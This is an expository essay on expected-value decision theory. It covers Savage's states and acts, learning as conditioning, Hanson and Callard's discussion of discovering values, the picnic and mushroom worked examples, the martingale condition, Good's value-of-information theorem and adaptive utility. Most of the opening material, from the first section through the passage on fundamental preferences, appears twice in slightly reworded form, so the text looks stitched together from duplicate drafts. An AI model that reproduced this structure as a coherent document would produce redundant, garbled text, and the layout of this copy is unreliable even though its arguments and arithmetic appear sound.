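# Learning what one values and changing what one values in expected-value decision theory

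## The model: fixed values, fixed facts, and learning as ruling out states

Expected-value decision theory is the standard formal account of rational choice under uncertainty. A person who follows it lists the ways things might be, gives each a probability, puts a number on how well each option would turn out in each case, and takes the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Economists, statisticians and philosophers who use versions of the theory broadly agree that she should respond to evidence about facts by revising her probabilities. It is less clear how the theory should treat changes in what she wants. Some look like discoveries, as when a man tries olives at forty and finds that he likes them. Others look more like replacements, as when a devout teenager loses her faith and no longer wants the things she used to pray for. Whether the theory can handle both kinds of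 change depends on which parts of it stay fixed while a person learns.

### States, acts and values

The form of the model that most people now use comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954 (Savage 1972). Savage calls whatever the person is uncertain about "the world", and defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". Exactly one state is true, and the person does not know which. A world can be as small as a single egg, which has two states, rotten and not rotten. A dozen eggs have 4,096 states, since any combination of them might be rotten. A world can also be as large as the entire history of the universe, though Savage thought that one too vague to be much use. An event is a set of states, so the event "exactly one egg in the dozen is rotten" contains twelve states.

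Consequences are what the person ends up with, and an act attaches one consequence to each state, according to a definition of Savage's that Karni (2017) quotes in *States of nature and the nature of states*. The usual layout is a table with acts down the side and states across the top. Johanna Thoma fills one in for a person wondering whether to live on a boat. The states are conditions outside her control that bear on what she should do, in this case whether or not the boat is seaworthy. Her acts are moving aboard and staying in her home town, and each cell holds what she would get, such as life on a boat with storm damage.

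Now give each state s a probability P(s), and write v(a, s) for how good the result of act a is if s is the true state. This number is the act's per-state value. The expected value of the act is

EV(a) = Σ P(s) × v(a, s), summed over all states s,

which is just an average of the per-state values in which likelier states weigh more. Savage did not help himself to these numbers. He started from a person's preferences among acts and proved that, if the preferences obey certain postulates, they fix both a probability for each event and a utility for each consequence. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* describes this theorem as the culmination of his whole enterprise.

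The economist Robin Hanson described how learning works in the usual framework to the philosopher Agnes Callard in *Aspiration*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting. He said the framework has a set of states, each with values and various facts, and a person learns which states are still possible. The values and facts in each state never change, but the averages change because they are taken over fewer states.

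Hanson was speaking off the cuff, but this is an accurate account of conditioning, the textbook rule for learning. Suppose the person learns that some event E is true. She drops every state in which E is false and rescales the rest so that their probabilities again sum to one:

P(s | E) = P(s) / P(E) if E is true in s, and 0 otherwise.

The states that the news does not rule out keep their relative odds, so if one was twice as likely as another before the news, it still is afterwards. The per-state values v(a, s) do not appear in the rule.

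### A picnic and a forecast

Someone has to decide whether to hold a picnic tomorrow. A dry picnic is worth 10 to her, a wet one −10, and staying at home 0. She thinks the chance of rain is 40 percent. Tonight she will hear a forecast, which is right four times out of five whether the day turns out wet or dry. A state must include everything relevant, which here means both the weather and the forecast, so there are four states.

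| State | Picnic's per-state value | Probability now | After a rain forecast | After a dry forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, rain forecast | −10 | 0.32 | 0.73 | excluded |
| Rain, dry forecast | −10 | 0.08 | excluded | 0.14 |
| Dry, rain forecast | 10 | 0.12 | 0.27 | excluded |
| Dry, dry forecast | 10 | 0.48 | excluded | 0.86 |
| Expected value of the picnic | | 2 | −4.5 | 7.1 |

Before the forecast, the dry states have a total probability of 0.60 and the wet ones 0.40, so the picnic's expected value is 0.60 × 10 − 0.40 × 10 = 2, which beats staying at home. If she then hears a forecast of rain, she rules out the two states with a dry forecast. Dividing the probabilities of the remaining two states by their total, 0.44, gives 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73 for rain and 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27 for dry. The picnic's expected value falls to about −4.5, so she stays at home. A dry forecast leaves the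 other two states, with a combined probability of 0.56, and the expected value rises to about 7.1. (The average of −4.5 and 7.1, weighted by the probabilities of the two forecasts, is 2, which is an instance of the martingale condition.) Neither forecast changes the values in the second column of the table, so a wet picnic is still worth −10 to her.

The forecast in this example is not very good, but it still rules out states because each state describes both the forecast and the weather. When she hears the radio forecast rain, she can't be sure that it will rain, but she can be sure that rain was forecast. She can therefore rule out the half of the states in which the forecast was dry. If the only states were rain and dry, the forecast would rule out neither and would only raise the probability of rain from 0.40 to 0.73.

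Karni treats Savage's best-known example in a very similar way. A man has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. He can break it straight into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Savage used two states, good and rotten. Karni points out that this implicitly assumes perfect inspection, so that the man would always reach the same verdict on the egg in the bowl as in the saucer. If inspection can go wrong, there are four states, because the egg might also pass in the bowl but fail in the saucer, or the reverse. Karni leaves the choice between two states and four to the man, because it depends on whether he thinks his inspections are infallible. Karni also notes that the man can break the egg only once, so he learns what one of his actions leads to but never what the others would have led to. Like the forecast, his evidence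 leaves a set of states possible.

Suppose the radio crackles and she is only 75 percent sure that she heard "rain". She then cannot rule out any state in the table. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed keeping the probabilities conditional on each forecast unchanged and averaging them using the new weights. The picnic's expected value is then 0.75 × (−4.5) + 0.25 × 7.1, or about −1.6. One can still model this as ruling out states by adding states that describe the exact crackle she heard, though she may have no words for it. Either way, the per-state values do not change.

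Ruling out states also cannot represent learning something that was already true in every state. Savage listed the decimal expansion of π among the things a person might be uncertain about, but he called the example anomalous because anyone could in principle work it out by thinking hard enough. A perfectly logical person cannot be uncertain about it. Callard raised the same problem with Hanson, using the example of a pupil who works out that a square built on the diagonal of another has twice its area. The pupil has surely learned something, but Hanson answered that, on a possible-worlds analysis, the pupil is defective for not having known it already. This gap also matters for values, because some of what people call finding out what they want involves only thinking about things they already knew, with no new observation. A model in which learning means ruling out states can represent this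 only if the states include the outcome of the thinking as one more unknown fact.

Conditioning can only remove states from the list, so it cannot add one the person never thought of. This is one reason to take seriously Savage's view that applying his theory outside a "small world" would be "preposterous", which Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*.

### Preferences that follow from beliefs, and preferences that don't

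Someone who prefers a picnic to staying at home may prefer to stay at home after hearing a forecast of rain. In ordinary speech her preference has changed, though nobody would say that she has become a different sort of person. Strohmaier and Messerli (2024), in *Preference Change*, use two lottery tickets to illustrate the difference between derived and fundamental preferences. You don't care which ticket you get until you learn that the left one has won, and then you care a great deal. Your preference for the left ticket is derived because it follows from wanting a winning ticket and believing that the left one is the winner. A fundamental preference is one that no other preference grounds or justifies in this way. When people are repeatedly asked why they prefer something, they tend to arrive at a fundamental preference and say that they just like it.

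Hanson put a case of this kind to Callard. In it, he visits Paris and discovers that it is charming at night, with quiet streets and nicely spaced lamps, two things he already knew he liked. Callard agreed that Hanson has not acquired a new value. He has a new derived preference for Paris, but his fundamental preferences are unchanged.

Hanson takes this idea further in *Old Folks See Culture Change*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He describes how much his culture's values on religion, patriotism, marriage and sex have shifted in his lifetime, and calls this a deep challenge to a theory in which agents revise their beliefs but never their preferences. He accepts the theory anyway, and argues that anyone who chooses to go along with the new values must therefore be treating them as subgoals that serve a deeper, constant value. He suggests that this deeper value is a wish for the respect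 of one's associates, which he suspects few people would be willing to embrace. Because he infers this psychology from the theory, his argument is only as strong as one's prior commitment to the theory.

Some changes of preference that come with new information are not derived ones. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of an outgoing person who learns from a letter that someone she loved has died, and afterwards no longer cares for parties. Her old liking for parties did not rest on a belief that this person was alive, so the news changed her preference without giving her a reason to like parties less. In the model, she excludes the states in which the person was alive, and the per-state values of going to a party also fall in the remaining states, but only the exclusion is learning in Hanson's sense.

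Not everyone accepts that fundamental preferences exist. The philosopher Richard Bradley has argued that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on what one believes. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that if every preference rested on others, the chain of reasons would either go on forever, which no finite brain could store, or run in a circle, which seems a bad way to justify anything. I don't think the picnic example requires settling this.

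## The model: fixed values, fixed facts, and learning as ruling out states

Expected-value decision theory is the standard formal account of rational choice under uncertainty. A person who follows it lists the ways things might be, gives each a probability, scores how well each option would turn out in each case, and takes the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Economists, statisticians and philosophers all use some version of the theory, and they broadly agree that such a person should revise her probabilities when she gets new evidence about the facts. It is harder to say how the theory should treat changes in what she wants. Some changes look like discoveries, as when a man tries olives and finds that he likes them. Others look more like replacements, as when a devout teenager loses her faith and no longer wants what she used to pray for. Whether the theory can handle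 both depends on which parts of it stay fixed while a person learns.

### States, acts and values

The form most people now use comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Savage (1972) calls whatever the person is uncertain about "the world" and defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". Exactly one state is true, and the person does not know which. If the world is a single egg, it has two states, rotten and not rotten. If it is a dozen eggs, it has 4,096, since any combination of them might be rotten. The world could also be the entire history of the universe, though Savage thought that choice too vague to adopt once and for all. An event is a set of states, so "exactly one egg in the dozen is rotten" is an event containing twelve states.

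Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, quotes Savage's definition of an act, which attaches one consequence to each state. Consequences are what the person ends up with, and states are conditions outside the person's control that bear on what they should do. The usual layout is a table with acts down the side and states across the top. Johanna Thoma fills one in for a person deciding whether to live on a boat. The boat is seaworthy or it isn't, the person can move aboard or stay in their home town, and each cell holds what they would get, such as life on a boat with storm damage.

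Now give each state s a probability P(s), and write v(a, s) for how good the result of act a is if s is the true state. This number is the act's per-state value. The expected value of the act is

EV(a) = Σ P(s) × v(a, s), summed over all states s,

which is just an average of the per-state values in which likelier states weigh more. Savage did not help himself to these numbers. He started from a person's preferences among acts and proved that, if the preferences obey certain postulates, they fix both a probability for each event and a utility for each consequence. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* describes this theorem as the culmination of his whole enterprise.

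The economist Robin Hanson explained how learning works in this model to the philosopher Agnes Callard in *Aspiration*, an episode of their podcast, Minds Almost Meeting. In the usual framework, he said, there is a set of states, each with values and various facts. A person learns which states are still possible. The values and facts in each state stay fixed, but the averages across states change because there are fewer states to average over.

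Hanson was speaking off the cuff, but this is an accurate account of conditioning, the textbook rule for learning. Suppose the person learns that some event E is true. She drops every state in which E is false and rescales the rest so that their probabilities again sum to one:

P(s | E) = P(s) / P(E) if E is true in s, and 0 otherwise.

The surviving states keep their relative odds, so if one was twice as likely as another before the news, it still is afterwards. The per-state values v(a, s) do not appear in the rule.

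### A picnic and a forecast

Someone has to decide whether to hold a picnic tomorrow. A dry picnic is worth 10 to her, a wet one −10, and staying at home 0. She thinks the chance of rain is 40 percent. Tonight she will hear a forecast, which is right four times out of five whether the day is wet or dry. A state specifies everything relevant, which here means both the weather and the forecast, so there are four states.

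| State | Picnic's per-state value | Probability now | After a rain forecast | After a dry forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, rain forecast | −10 | 0.32 | 0.73 | excluded |
| Rain, dry forecast | −10 | 0.08 | excluded | 0.14 |
| Dry, rain forecast | 10 | 0.12 | 0.27 | excluded |
| Dry, dry forecast | 10 | 0.48 | excluded | 0.86 |
| Expected value of the picnic | | 2 | −4.5 | 7.1 |

Before the forecast, the dry states have a total probability of 0.60 and the wet ones 0.40, so the picnic's expected value is 0.60 × 10 − 0.40 × 10 = 2, which beats staying at home. If she then hears a forecast of rain, she rules out the two states with a dry forecast. Dividing the probabilities of the remaining two by their total, 0.44, gives 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73 for wet and 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27 for dry. The picnic's expected value falls to about −4.5, so she stays at home. A dry forecast leaves the other two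 states, with a combined probability of 0.56, and the expected value rises to about 7.1. Weighted by the chances of the two forecasts, −4.5 and 7.1 average to 2, which is an instance of the martingale condition. Neither forecast changes the values in the second column of the table, so a wet picnic is still worth −10 to her.

The forecast in this example is not very good, but it still rules out states if each state describes both the weather and the forecast. Hearing a forecast of rain eliminates the half of the states in which she hears a forecast of dry weather, because she is sure of what she heard on the radio even though she can't be sure that it will rain. If the only states were rain and dry, the same forecast would eliminate neither and would only raise the probability of rain from 0.40 to 0.73.

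Karni treats Savage's omelet example in a very similar way. A man has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Savage used two states, good and rotten. Karni points out that this assumes perfect inspection, so that the egg would always give the same result in the bowl as in the saucer. If inspection can go wrong, there are four states, including one in which the egg would pass in the bowl and fail in the saucer and one in which it would do the reverse. Karni leaves the choice between two states and four to the man, because it depends on whether he thinks his inspections are infallible. Karni also notes that the man can break the egg only once, so he learns what one of his actions leads to but not what the others would have led to, and his evidence leaves him with a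 set of states, as the forecast did.

Suppose the radio crackles and she is only 75 percent sure that she heard "rain". She can't rule out any state in the table. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed keeping the probabilities conditional on each forecast as they were and averaging them using the new weights. The picnic's expected value is then 0.75 × (−4.5) + 0.25 × 7.1, or about −1.6. One can still model this as ruling out states by adding states that describe the exact crackle she heard, though she may have no words for it. The per-state values don't change under either method.

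Ruling out states can't represent learning something that was already true in every state. Savage recognized this problem when he listed the decimal expansion of π among his examples of things a person might be uncertain about. He called the example a little anomalous, since anyone could in principle get the answer by thinking hard enough, and a perfectly logical person cannot be uncertain about it. Callard pressed a similar point on Hanson with an example from geometry: a pupil who works out that the square on the diagonal of another square has twice its area has surely learned something. Hanson answered that, on a possible-worlds analysis, the pupil is simply defective for not having known it already. This gap also affects values, because some of what people call finding out what they want involves only thinking about things they already knew. If learning means ruling out states, that doesn't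 count as learning unless the states include the outcome of the thinking as one more unknown fact.

Conditioning can only remove states from the list, so it cannot add a state the person never thought of. This is one reason to take Savage's own caution seriously. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world.

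### Preferences that follow from beliefs, and preferences that don't

Suppose someone prefers a picnic to staying at home, but a forecast of rain reverses her preference. In ordinary speech her preference has changed, yet nobody would say that she has become a different sort of person. Strohmaier and Messerli (2024), in *Preference Change*, use two lottery tickets to distinguish derived preferences from fundamental ones. You don't care which ticket you get until you learn that the left one has won. Your preference for the left ticket is then derived, because it follows from wanting a winning ticket and believing that the left one is the winner. A fundamental preference is one that no other preference grounds or justifies in this way. People tend to arrive at one when somebody keeps asking them why they prefer something and they end up saying that they just like it.

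Hanson gave Callard a case of this kind, in which he goes to Paris and discovers that it is charming at night, with quiet streets and nicely spaced lamps. Callard agreed that if he knew all along that he liked these things, he hasn't acquired a new value. He has a new derived preference for Paris, but his fundamental preferences are the same as before.

Hanson takes the idea much further in Overcoming Bias' *Old Folks See Culture Change*. He describes how much his culture's values on religion, patriotism, marriage and sex have shifted in his lifetime, and calls this a deep challenge to a theory in which agents revise their beliefs but never their preferences. He accepts the theory anyway, and argues that anyone who chooses to go along with the new values must be treating them as subgoals that serve something deeper and constant. One candidate he offers is a wish for the respect of one's associates,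 though he suspects that few people would simply embrace that. Because he infers this psychology from the theory, his argument is only as strong as one's prior commitment to the theory.

Some changes of preference that come with new information are not derived. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of an outgoing person who learns from a letter that someone she loved has died, and afterwards no longer cares for parties. Her liking for parties did not rest on a belief that this person was alive, so the news changed her preference without giving her a reason to like parties less. In the model, she learns in Hanson's sense only by excluding the states in which the person was alive. The per-state values of going to a party also fall in the remaining states, and this is a separate change in what she values.

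Not everyone accepts that fundamental preferences exist. The philosopher Richard Bradley has argued that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on what one believes. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that if every preference rested on others, the chain of reasons would have to either go on forever, which no finite brain could store, or run in a circle, which looks like a bad way to justify anything. The picnic example works whoever is right, because it only requires some values to stay fixed during the decision.

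What looks like a change of values can be learning about a distinction that the model's states leave out. Suppose the park is equally likely to have a pavilion or not, and a wet picnic is worth −2 with a pavilion and −18 without one. The −10 in the four-state table is then an average of these two values. If she finds out that there is a pavilion, her value for a wet picnic rises from −10 to −2, which in that table looks exactly like a change of values. As Savage explains, a smaller world comes from a larger one by neglecting some distinctions, so each state of the smaller world stands for a set of states of the larger. If the states also specify whether there is a pavilion, there are eight of them, and her discovery only rules some out. Before calling anything a value change, then, one has to ask whether a finer set of states would represent it as learning.

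Hanson illustrated the difference between learning values and changing them by comparing values with the weather, which he can learn about but doesn't change. His other example was education. Schools might make students better, or they might only reveal to employers which students were already better, and the employer meets a capable graduate either way.

Suppose instead that the woman's values actually change. No forecast arrives and all four states keep their probabilities, but she comes to enjoy the rain somewhat, so the value of a wet picnic rises from −10 to 2.86. The expected value of the picnic is now 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 2.86, or about 7.1, the same as after a dry forecast. Someone who sees only how keen she is on the picnic can't tell whether she heard a dry forecast or her tastes changed. Rain would reveal the difference, because she would wish she had stayed at home if she had only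 heard the forecast, but would still enjoy the picnic if her tastes had changed.

Hanson told Callard that he wasn't convinced the distinction matters much, since people could cope with either. But he gives a decent reason to think it matters in his blog post. He writes that further experience can repair a damaged belief, but a person whose deep values have changed won't want to change them back.

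### Where the value sits

So far the per-state value has depended on both the act and the state. Savage's stricter set-up attaches a utility u to consequences alone, so that v(a, s) = u(a(s)), where a(s) is the consequence of act a in state s. When the person learns something, only the probabilities change, while the utilities and the consequence of each act in each state stay fixed. This set-up requires a given consequence to be worth the same whichever state is true. The textbook chapter *State independence* treats such outcomes as a key element of the theory, which gives unique probabilities and utilities.

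This becomes a problem when the person is unsure of her own tastes. Hanson wanted to say that he would like Paris in some states and not in others, and that he finds out which kind he is in by going there. We can call these taste states, since they differ in what the person likes or would like. Suppose our picnicker has never been out in warm summer rain and might enjoy it. In some of her states a wet picnic is worth −10 and in others, say, 4, but Savage's u assigns it only one number.

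She can redescribe the consequence, replacing "a wet picnic" with "a miserable wet picnic" in some cells and "a cheerful wet picnic" in others, and each of those can have a single utility. This is in Savage's spirit. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, quotes him as saying that consequences might be called "states of the person", and concludes that "umbrella in the rain" is not a proper consequence, because it mentions the weather, and neither is "umbrella", because it isn't a condition of anybody. "Getting pleasantly wet" is a proper consequence, and could come from a cold shower on a hot day or a hot one on a cold day. How far to push redescription is less clear. Savage discussed concrete examples with the economist Robert Aumann in letters that include Aumann (1987), *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Modica quotes Savage's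 remark that the consequences he had offered Aumann were "not ultimate" and that an ultimate analysis probably doesn't exist.

A stranger problem is that Savage's theorem requires preferences over every function from states to consequences. One such function is an act that delivers a cheerful wet picnic in every state, even when the day is dry or the picnic is for a woman who hates rain. It is hard to know what one would be ranking when comparing this act with others.

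The alternative is to relax the requirement and let the value of a consequence depend on the state, as Hanson's "values per state" already does. Then we can no longer recover her probabilities from her choices. In the original picnic, rain contributes 0.40 × (−10) = −4 to the total and dry weather contributes 0.60 × 10 = 6. Suppose we halve the probability of rain to 0.20 and double all the values in rainy states, then raise the probability of dry weather to 0.80 and multiply all the values in dry states by 0.75. Rain still contributes −4 and dry weather still contributes 6. The contributions to any other act are also unchanged, so two people who differed in this way would make all the same choices despite having quite different beliefs about the weather. This is a serious problem for Savage, who wanted to derive beliefs from preferences, but not for someone who takes the probabilities as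 given and asks how learning changes the averages.

Jeffrey, together with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, took a different route and did away with the separation altogether. In their framework there is one kind of object, the proposition, and "it rains", "I hold the picnic" and "I enjoy rain" are all propositions with a probability and a desirability. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways in which it could be true:

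V(A) = Σ P(s | A) × V(A and s),

where the propositions s are mutually exclusive and cover all the cases. If her decision tells her nothing about the weather, "I hold the picnic" has a desirability of 2, as before. But "I hold the picnic and the forecast is for rain" is a proposition too, and its desirability was −4.5 before she ever turned on the radio. When she hears the forecast, she moves from one entry to another that was there all along.

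What stays fixed here takes a little more care to state. Bolker's version has no smallest propositions, since one can always divide a proposition further, so strictly speaking there are no states at the bottom to carry fixed values. The counterpart is this: any proposition specific enough to imply the evidence keeps its desirability when the evidence comes in. "Picnic, forecast of rain, rain" stays at −10. A vaguer proposition, such as "picnic", moves. (Jeffrey also sets the desirability of a certainty at zero, because it is no news, so after learning all the numbers shift by the same amount. No comparison changes.)

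This framework treats tastes like any other propositions, so the desirability of "a wet picnic" can depend on whether "I enjoy rain" is true. But uniqueness is lost here too, because the preferences in Bolker's theorem do not determine a single probability function (Steele and Stefánsson 2020, *Notes to Decision Theory*).

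## Tasting mushrooms: finding out what one likes

On Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson asked Callard to suppose that he had never eaten mushrooms and was handed a plate of them. He thinks they look icky, but he tries a couple and likes them, so he has learned an intrinsic value, something he values for its own sake. Callard placed this at the easy end of a spectrum, where one only has to try the thing. Hanson then spread the story over several meals. He enjoys a lasagna but refuses to believe that the few mushrooms in it had anything to do with that. He enjoys a brown sauce, hears that it is a mushroom sauce, and credits the other ingredients. Finally he enjoys a dish of nothing but mushrooms and has to admit that he likes them.

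Their other example was Paris, where Hanson finds the quiet streets and well-spaced lamps that he has always liked. Callard contrasted him with a visitor who has always hated cities and walking at night, but finds in Paris that he enjoys walking through a city at night. In *Preference Discovery*, the economists Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) use the term "institutional learning" for learning about objective circumstances, as Hanson does, and "value learning" for learning about one's own tastes, as the visitor does, following earlier work by Braga and Starmer.

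Hanson thought the usual framework could handle value learning as well, provided that the states include tastes.

### Putting tastes into the states

A woman who has never eaten mushrooms thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she would like them. Eating a plate of mushrooms is worth 10 to her if she likes them and −5 if she doesn't, and refusing is worth 0. The expected value of eating is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5, so she refuses. She would accept if she thought the chance was above one in three.

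Before the plate comes round, a friend offers her some mushroom sauce. She has a 0.8 chance of enjoying it if she likes mushrooms. If she doesn't, the chance is still 0.4, because Hanson's excuse is reasonable and a sauce has other ingredients. Each state must now specify both whether she likes mushrooms and whether she enjoys the sauce.

| State | Plate's per-state value | Probability now | After enjoying the sauce | After not enjoying it |
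|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes mushrooms, enjoys sauce | 10 | 0.24 | 0.46 | excluded |
| Likes mushrooms, doesn't enjoy sauce | 10 | 0.06 | excluded | 0.125 |
| Dislikes mushrooms, enjoys sauce | −5 | 0.28 | 0.54 | excluded |
| Dislikes mushrooms, doesn't enjoy sauce | −5 | 0.42 | excluded | 0.875 |
| Expected value of eating the plate | | −0.5 | 1.9 | −3.1 |

If she enjoys the sauce, she rules out the two states in which she doesn't. The other two have a total probability of 0.52, so the chance that she likes mushrooms rises to 0.24 / 0.52, or about 0.46. The expected value of the plate rises to about 1.9, and she accepts it. If she doesn't enjoy the sauce, the chance that she likes mushrooms falls to 0.06 / 0.48 = 0.125, the expected value falls to about −3.1, and she refuses the plate, as she would have before tasting the sauce. In both cases, every number in the second column stays the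 same as it was before dinner, although her friends would say that the sauce had changed what she wants.

Evidence about tastes accumulates like other evidence. Enjoying the sauce is twice as likely if she likes mushrooms as if she doesn't, so it doubles the odds that she likes them, from 3:7 to 6:7. Suppose she then enjoys an equally informative lasagna, whose other ingredients are different enough for it to count as separate evidence. The odds double again, to 12:7, and the plate's expected value rises to about 4.5. Hanson's diner remained unconvinced after both dishes, which would make sense if he had started much surer that he disliked mushrooms.

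Averaging raises a problem here that it didn't for the picnic, because the 10 belongs to a woman who likes mushrooms and the −5 to a woman who doesn't. The average only makes sense if both numbers are on the same scale. Suppose we double every value in the states in which she likes mushrooms. A woman who knew she liked them would make the same choices as before, since 20 is still more than 0. But the undecided woman's expected value for the plate would go from −0.5 to 2.5, and she would eat it. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier warns that decisions based on averages over possible utility functions are sensitive to how one represents those functions.

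One remedy is to find options whose value doesn't depend on the uncertain taste. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, assumes that there is a best option worth 1 and a worst option worth 0 whatever the person's tastes turn out to be. The woman could set refusing the plate at 0 and her favourite cheese, which she knows well, at 10. The value of 10 for mushrooms if she likes them then means that she would enjoy them as much as the cheese. The value of −5 if she dislikes them means that she would be indifferent between refusing the plate and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of the cheese and a two-in-three chance of mushrooms she dislikes.

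### Why she can't expect to be won over

The sauce will move the plate's expected value to 1.92 with probability 0.52 and to −3.13 with probability 0.48 (keeping one more decimal place than in the table). The weighted average is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is where she started. The picnic forecast had the same property, and it follows from conditioning for any set of states and any signal. Write e for a possible result of the signal, such as enjoying the sauce, and EV(a | e) for the expected value of option a after learning e. Then

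Σₑ P(e) × EV(a | e)

= Σₑ P(e) × Σₛ P(s | e) × v(a, s)

= Σₛ v(a, s) × Σₑ P(s and e)

= Σₛ P(s) × v(a, s)

= EV(a).

The second line expands EV(a | e). In the third, P(e) × P(s | e) becomes P(s and e), the probability that s is the true state and the result is e. Summing this over all the results gives P(s), because exactly one result will occur. The third line also moves v(a, s) outside the sum over results, which is allowed only because v(a, s) is the same number whatever she learns.

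This is the martingale condition. A quantity is a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. The woman may well expect to change her mind about mushrooms, since she has a 52 percent chance of accepting the plate after the sauce. But she can't expect the sauce to raise her estimate of the plate on average, because then her estimate should already be higher.

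This holds only if choosing the option is not itself evidence about the signal. Savage's set-up meets this condition because the probabilities of the states don't depend on what she chooses. In Jeffrey's, the desirability of "I eat the plate" uses probabilities conditional on her eating it. Suppose people who accept plates of mushrooms tend to be adventurous eaters who enjoy most sauces. If she supposes that she will accept, she gives herself a 70 percent chance of enjoying the sauce, though her acceptance would tell her nothing more about mushrooms once she knew whether she had enjoyed it. The desirability of eating the plate is then 0.7 × 1.92 + 0.3 × (−3.13), or about 0.4. But the average over what she expects to learn is still −0.5, because without supposing that she will accept, she gives herself only a 52 percent chance of enjoying the sauce.

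### What a taste is worth

Tasting the sauce does not change the plate's expected value on average, but it is still useful to her because she can taste it before deciding whether to eat the plate. If she enjoys the sauce, she will eat the plate, with an expected value of 1.92. If she doesn't, she will refuse it and get 0. Before she tastes the sauce, her prospects are therefore worth 0.52 × 1.92 + 0.48 × 0 = 1, compared with 0 if she has to decide without tasting it. The information she gets from tasting is worth 1 to her, apart from any pleasure in eating the sauce.

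A free morsel that settled whether she likes mushrooms would be worth more. She would then eat the plate if she likes them and leave it otherwise, which is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. No other evidence about her taste for mushrooms can be worth more for a single plate.

In 1967, the British statistician I. J. Good published a general proof that free information never lowers expected value. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that, by Good's proof, a coherent agent in Savage's theory always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds that Janina Hosiasson also anticipated it, in a 1931 paper that later writers neglected.

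The proof is short once we have the martingale condition. Someone who chooses without the information has to pick a single option a, and the expected value of that option is an average of its expected values after each possible result. Someone who learns the result first could still pick a every time and do equally well. She can also switch to another option whenever the result favours it. In symbols,

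maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × EV(a | e) ≤ Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EV(a | e),

where maxₐ means the value for the best available option. The right-hand side is strictly larger if some result that might occur would make her abandon the option she would otherwise have chosen.

If no result would make her do that, the information is worth nothing. Suppose a lasagna contains so few mushrooms that she has a 0.42 chance of enjoying it if she likes mushrooms and a 0.40 chance if she doesn't. Enjoying it raises the probability that she likes mushrooms from 0.30 to 0.31, which is still below one in three, so she refuses the plate whether or not she enjoys the lasagna.

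Tasting something also doesn't guarantee a clear result. Hanson pointed out that a visitor to Paris who was lost in thought, or angry about a phone call, might not notice how nice it was at night. Perhaps the woman talked through the whole meal and is only 75 percent sure that she enjoyed the sauce. Using Jeffrey's rule for the crackling radio, she now values the plate at 0.75 × 1.92 + 0.25 × (−3.13), or about 0.7, and only barely accepts it. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to people who learn in this uncertain way, so free information can't lower expected value even when it is uncertain.

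Good's conclusion holds only under certain conditions. Wolfgang Schwarz, who goes through the proof's presuppositions in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls it "clearly false" as a general claim about informed and uninformed decisions. The information has to be free in a broad sense, so that getting it neither costs money nor reduces enjoyment. A person who reads the last page of a detective novel before deciding whether to buy it learns something relevant but spoils the book. Getting the information also must not affect the events that determine how well her options turn out. In the mushroom case, she may learn from tasting the sauce whether she likes mushrooms, but the tasting must not make her like them.

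### Paying to find out

Suppose nobody offers her sauce or a free morsel, so she can only find out whether she likes mushrooms by eating the plate. If this is the last plate she will ever be offered, she should refuse, because its expected value is −0.5. If she will get the same offer tomorrow, she should eat tonight. She loses 0.5 in expectation, but she will know tomorrow whether to accept, and we have just seen that this knowledge is worth 3.

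In the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed a theory of such choices called adaptive utility. The person's utility function contains an unknown quantity, such as how much she enjoys mushrooms, and she has probabilities for its possible values. After each experience, she compares her enjoyment with what she had expected and revises the probabilities by conditioning. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe exploratory consumption as an investment whose return is information, and add that investing more early on reveals the form of the utility function sooner. Houlding (2008), in the doctoral thesis *Sequential decision making with adaptive utility*, writes that the theory then attracted little interest for decades, and set out to supply its missing foundations.

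Cooke's model covers the simplest version of this problem, with one thing to consume today and one choice to make tomorrow. The taste states are possible utility functions u, each with a probability μ(u). Today the person consumes c. Tomorrow she chooses from a menu A, which she has settled on in advance, and δ is the weight she gives tomorrow relative to today. If c is a definite item and not a lottery, Cooke's formula for the value of the pair is

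W(c, A) = Σ μ(u) × [u(c) + δ × max E(u′(a) | u′(c) = u(c))],

where the sum runs over the utility functions u and the maximum over the options a on the menu. The term u(c) is what she enjoys today if u is her true utility function. Having consumed c, she knows exactly how much she enjoyed it, so she rules out every utility function u′ that gives c a different value. She then picks the option on the menu with the highest average over the functions that are left.

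Let δ be 0.9 for the woman with the mushrooms. If she can choose freely tomorrow between eating and refusing, eating tonight is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.2, and refusing both tonight and tomorrow is worth 0, so she eats. If there will be no mushrooms tomorrow, eating tonight is worth −0.5, so she refuses. An observer who saw only tonight's choices might conclude that she likes mushrooms in the first case but not in the second, even though her beliefs and tastes are the same in both.

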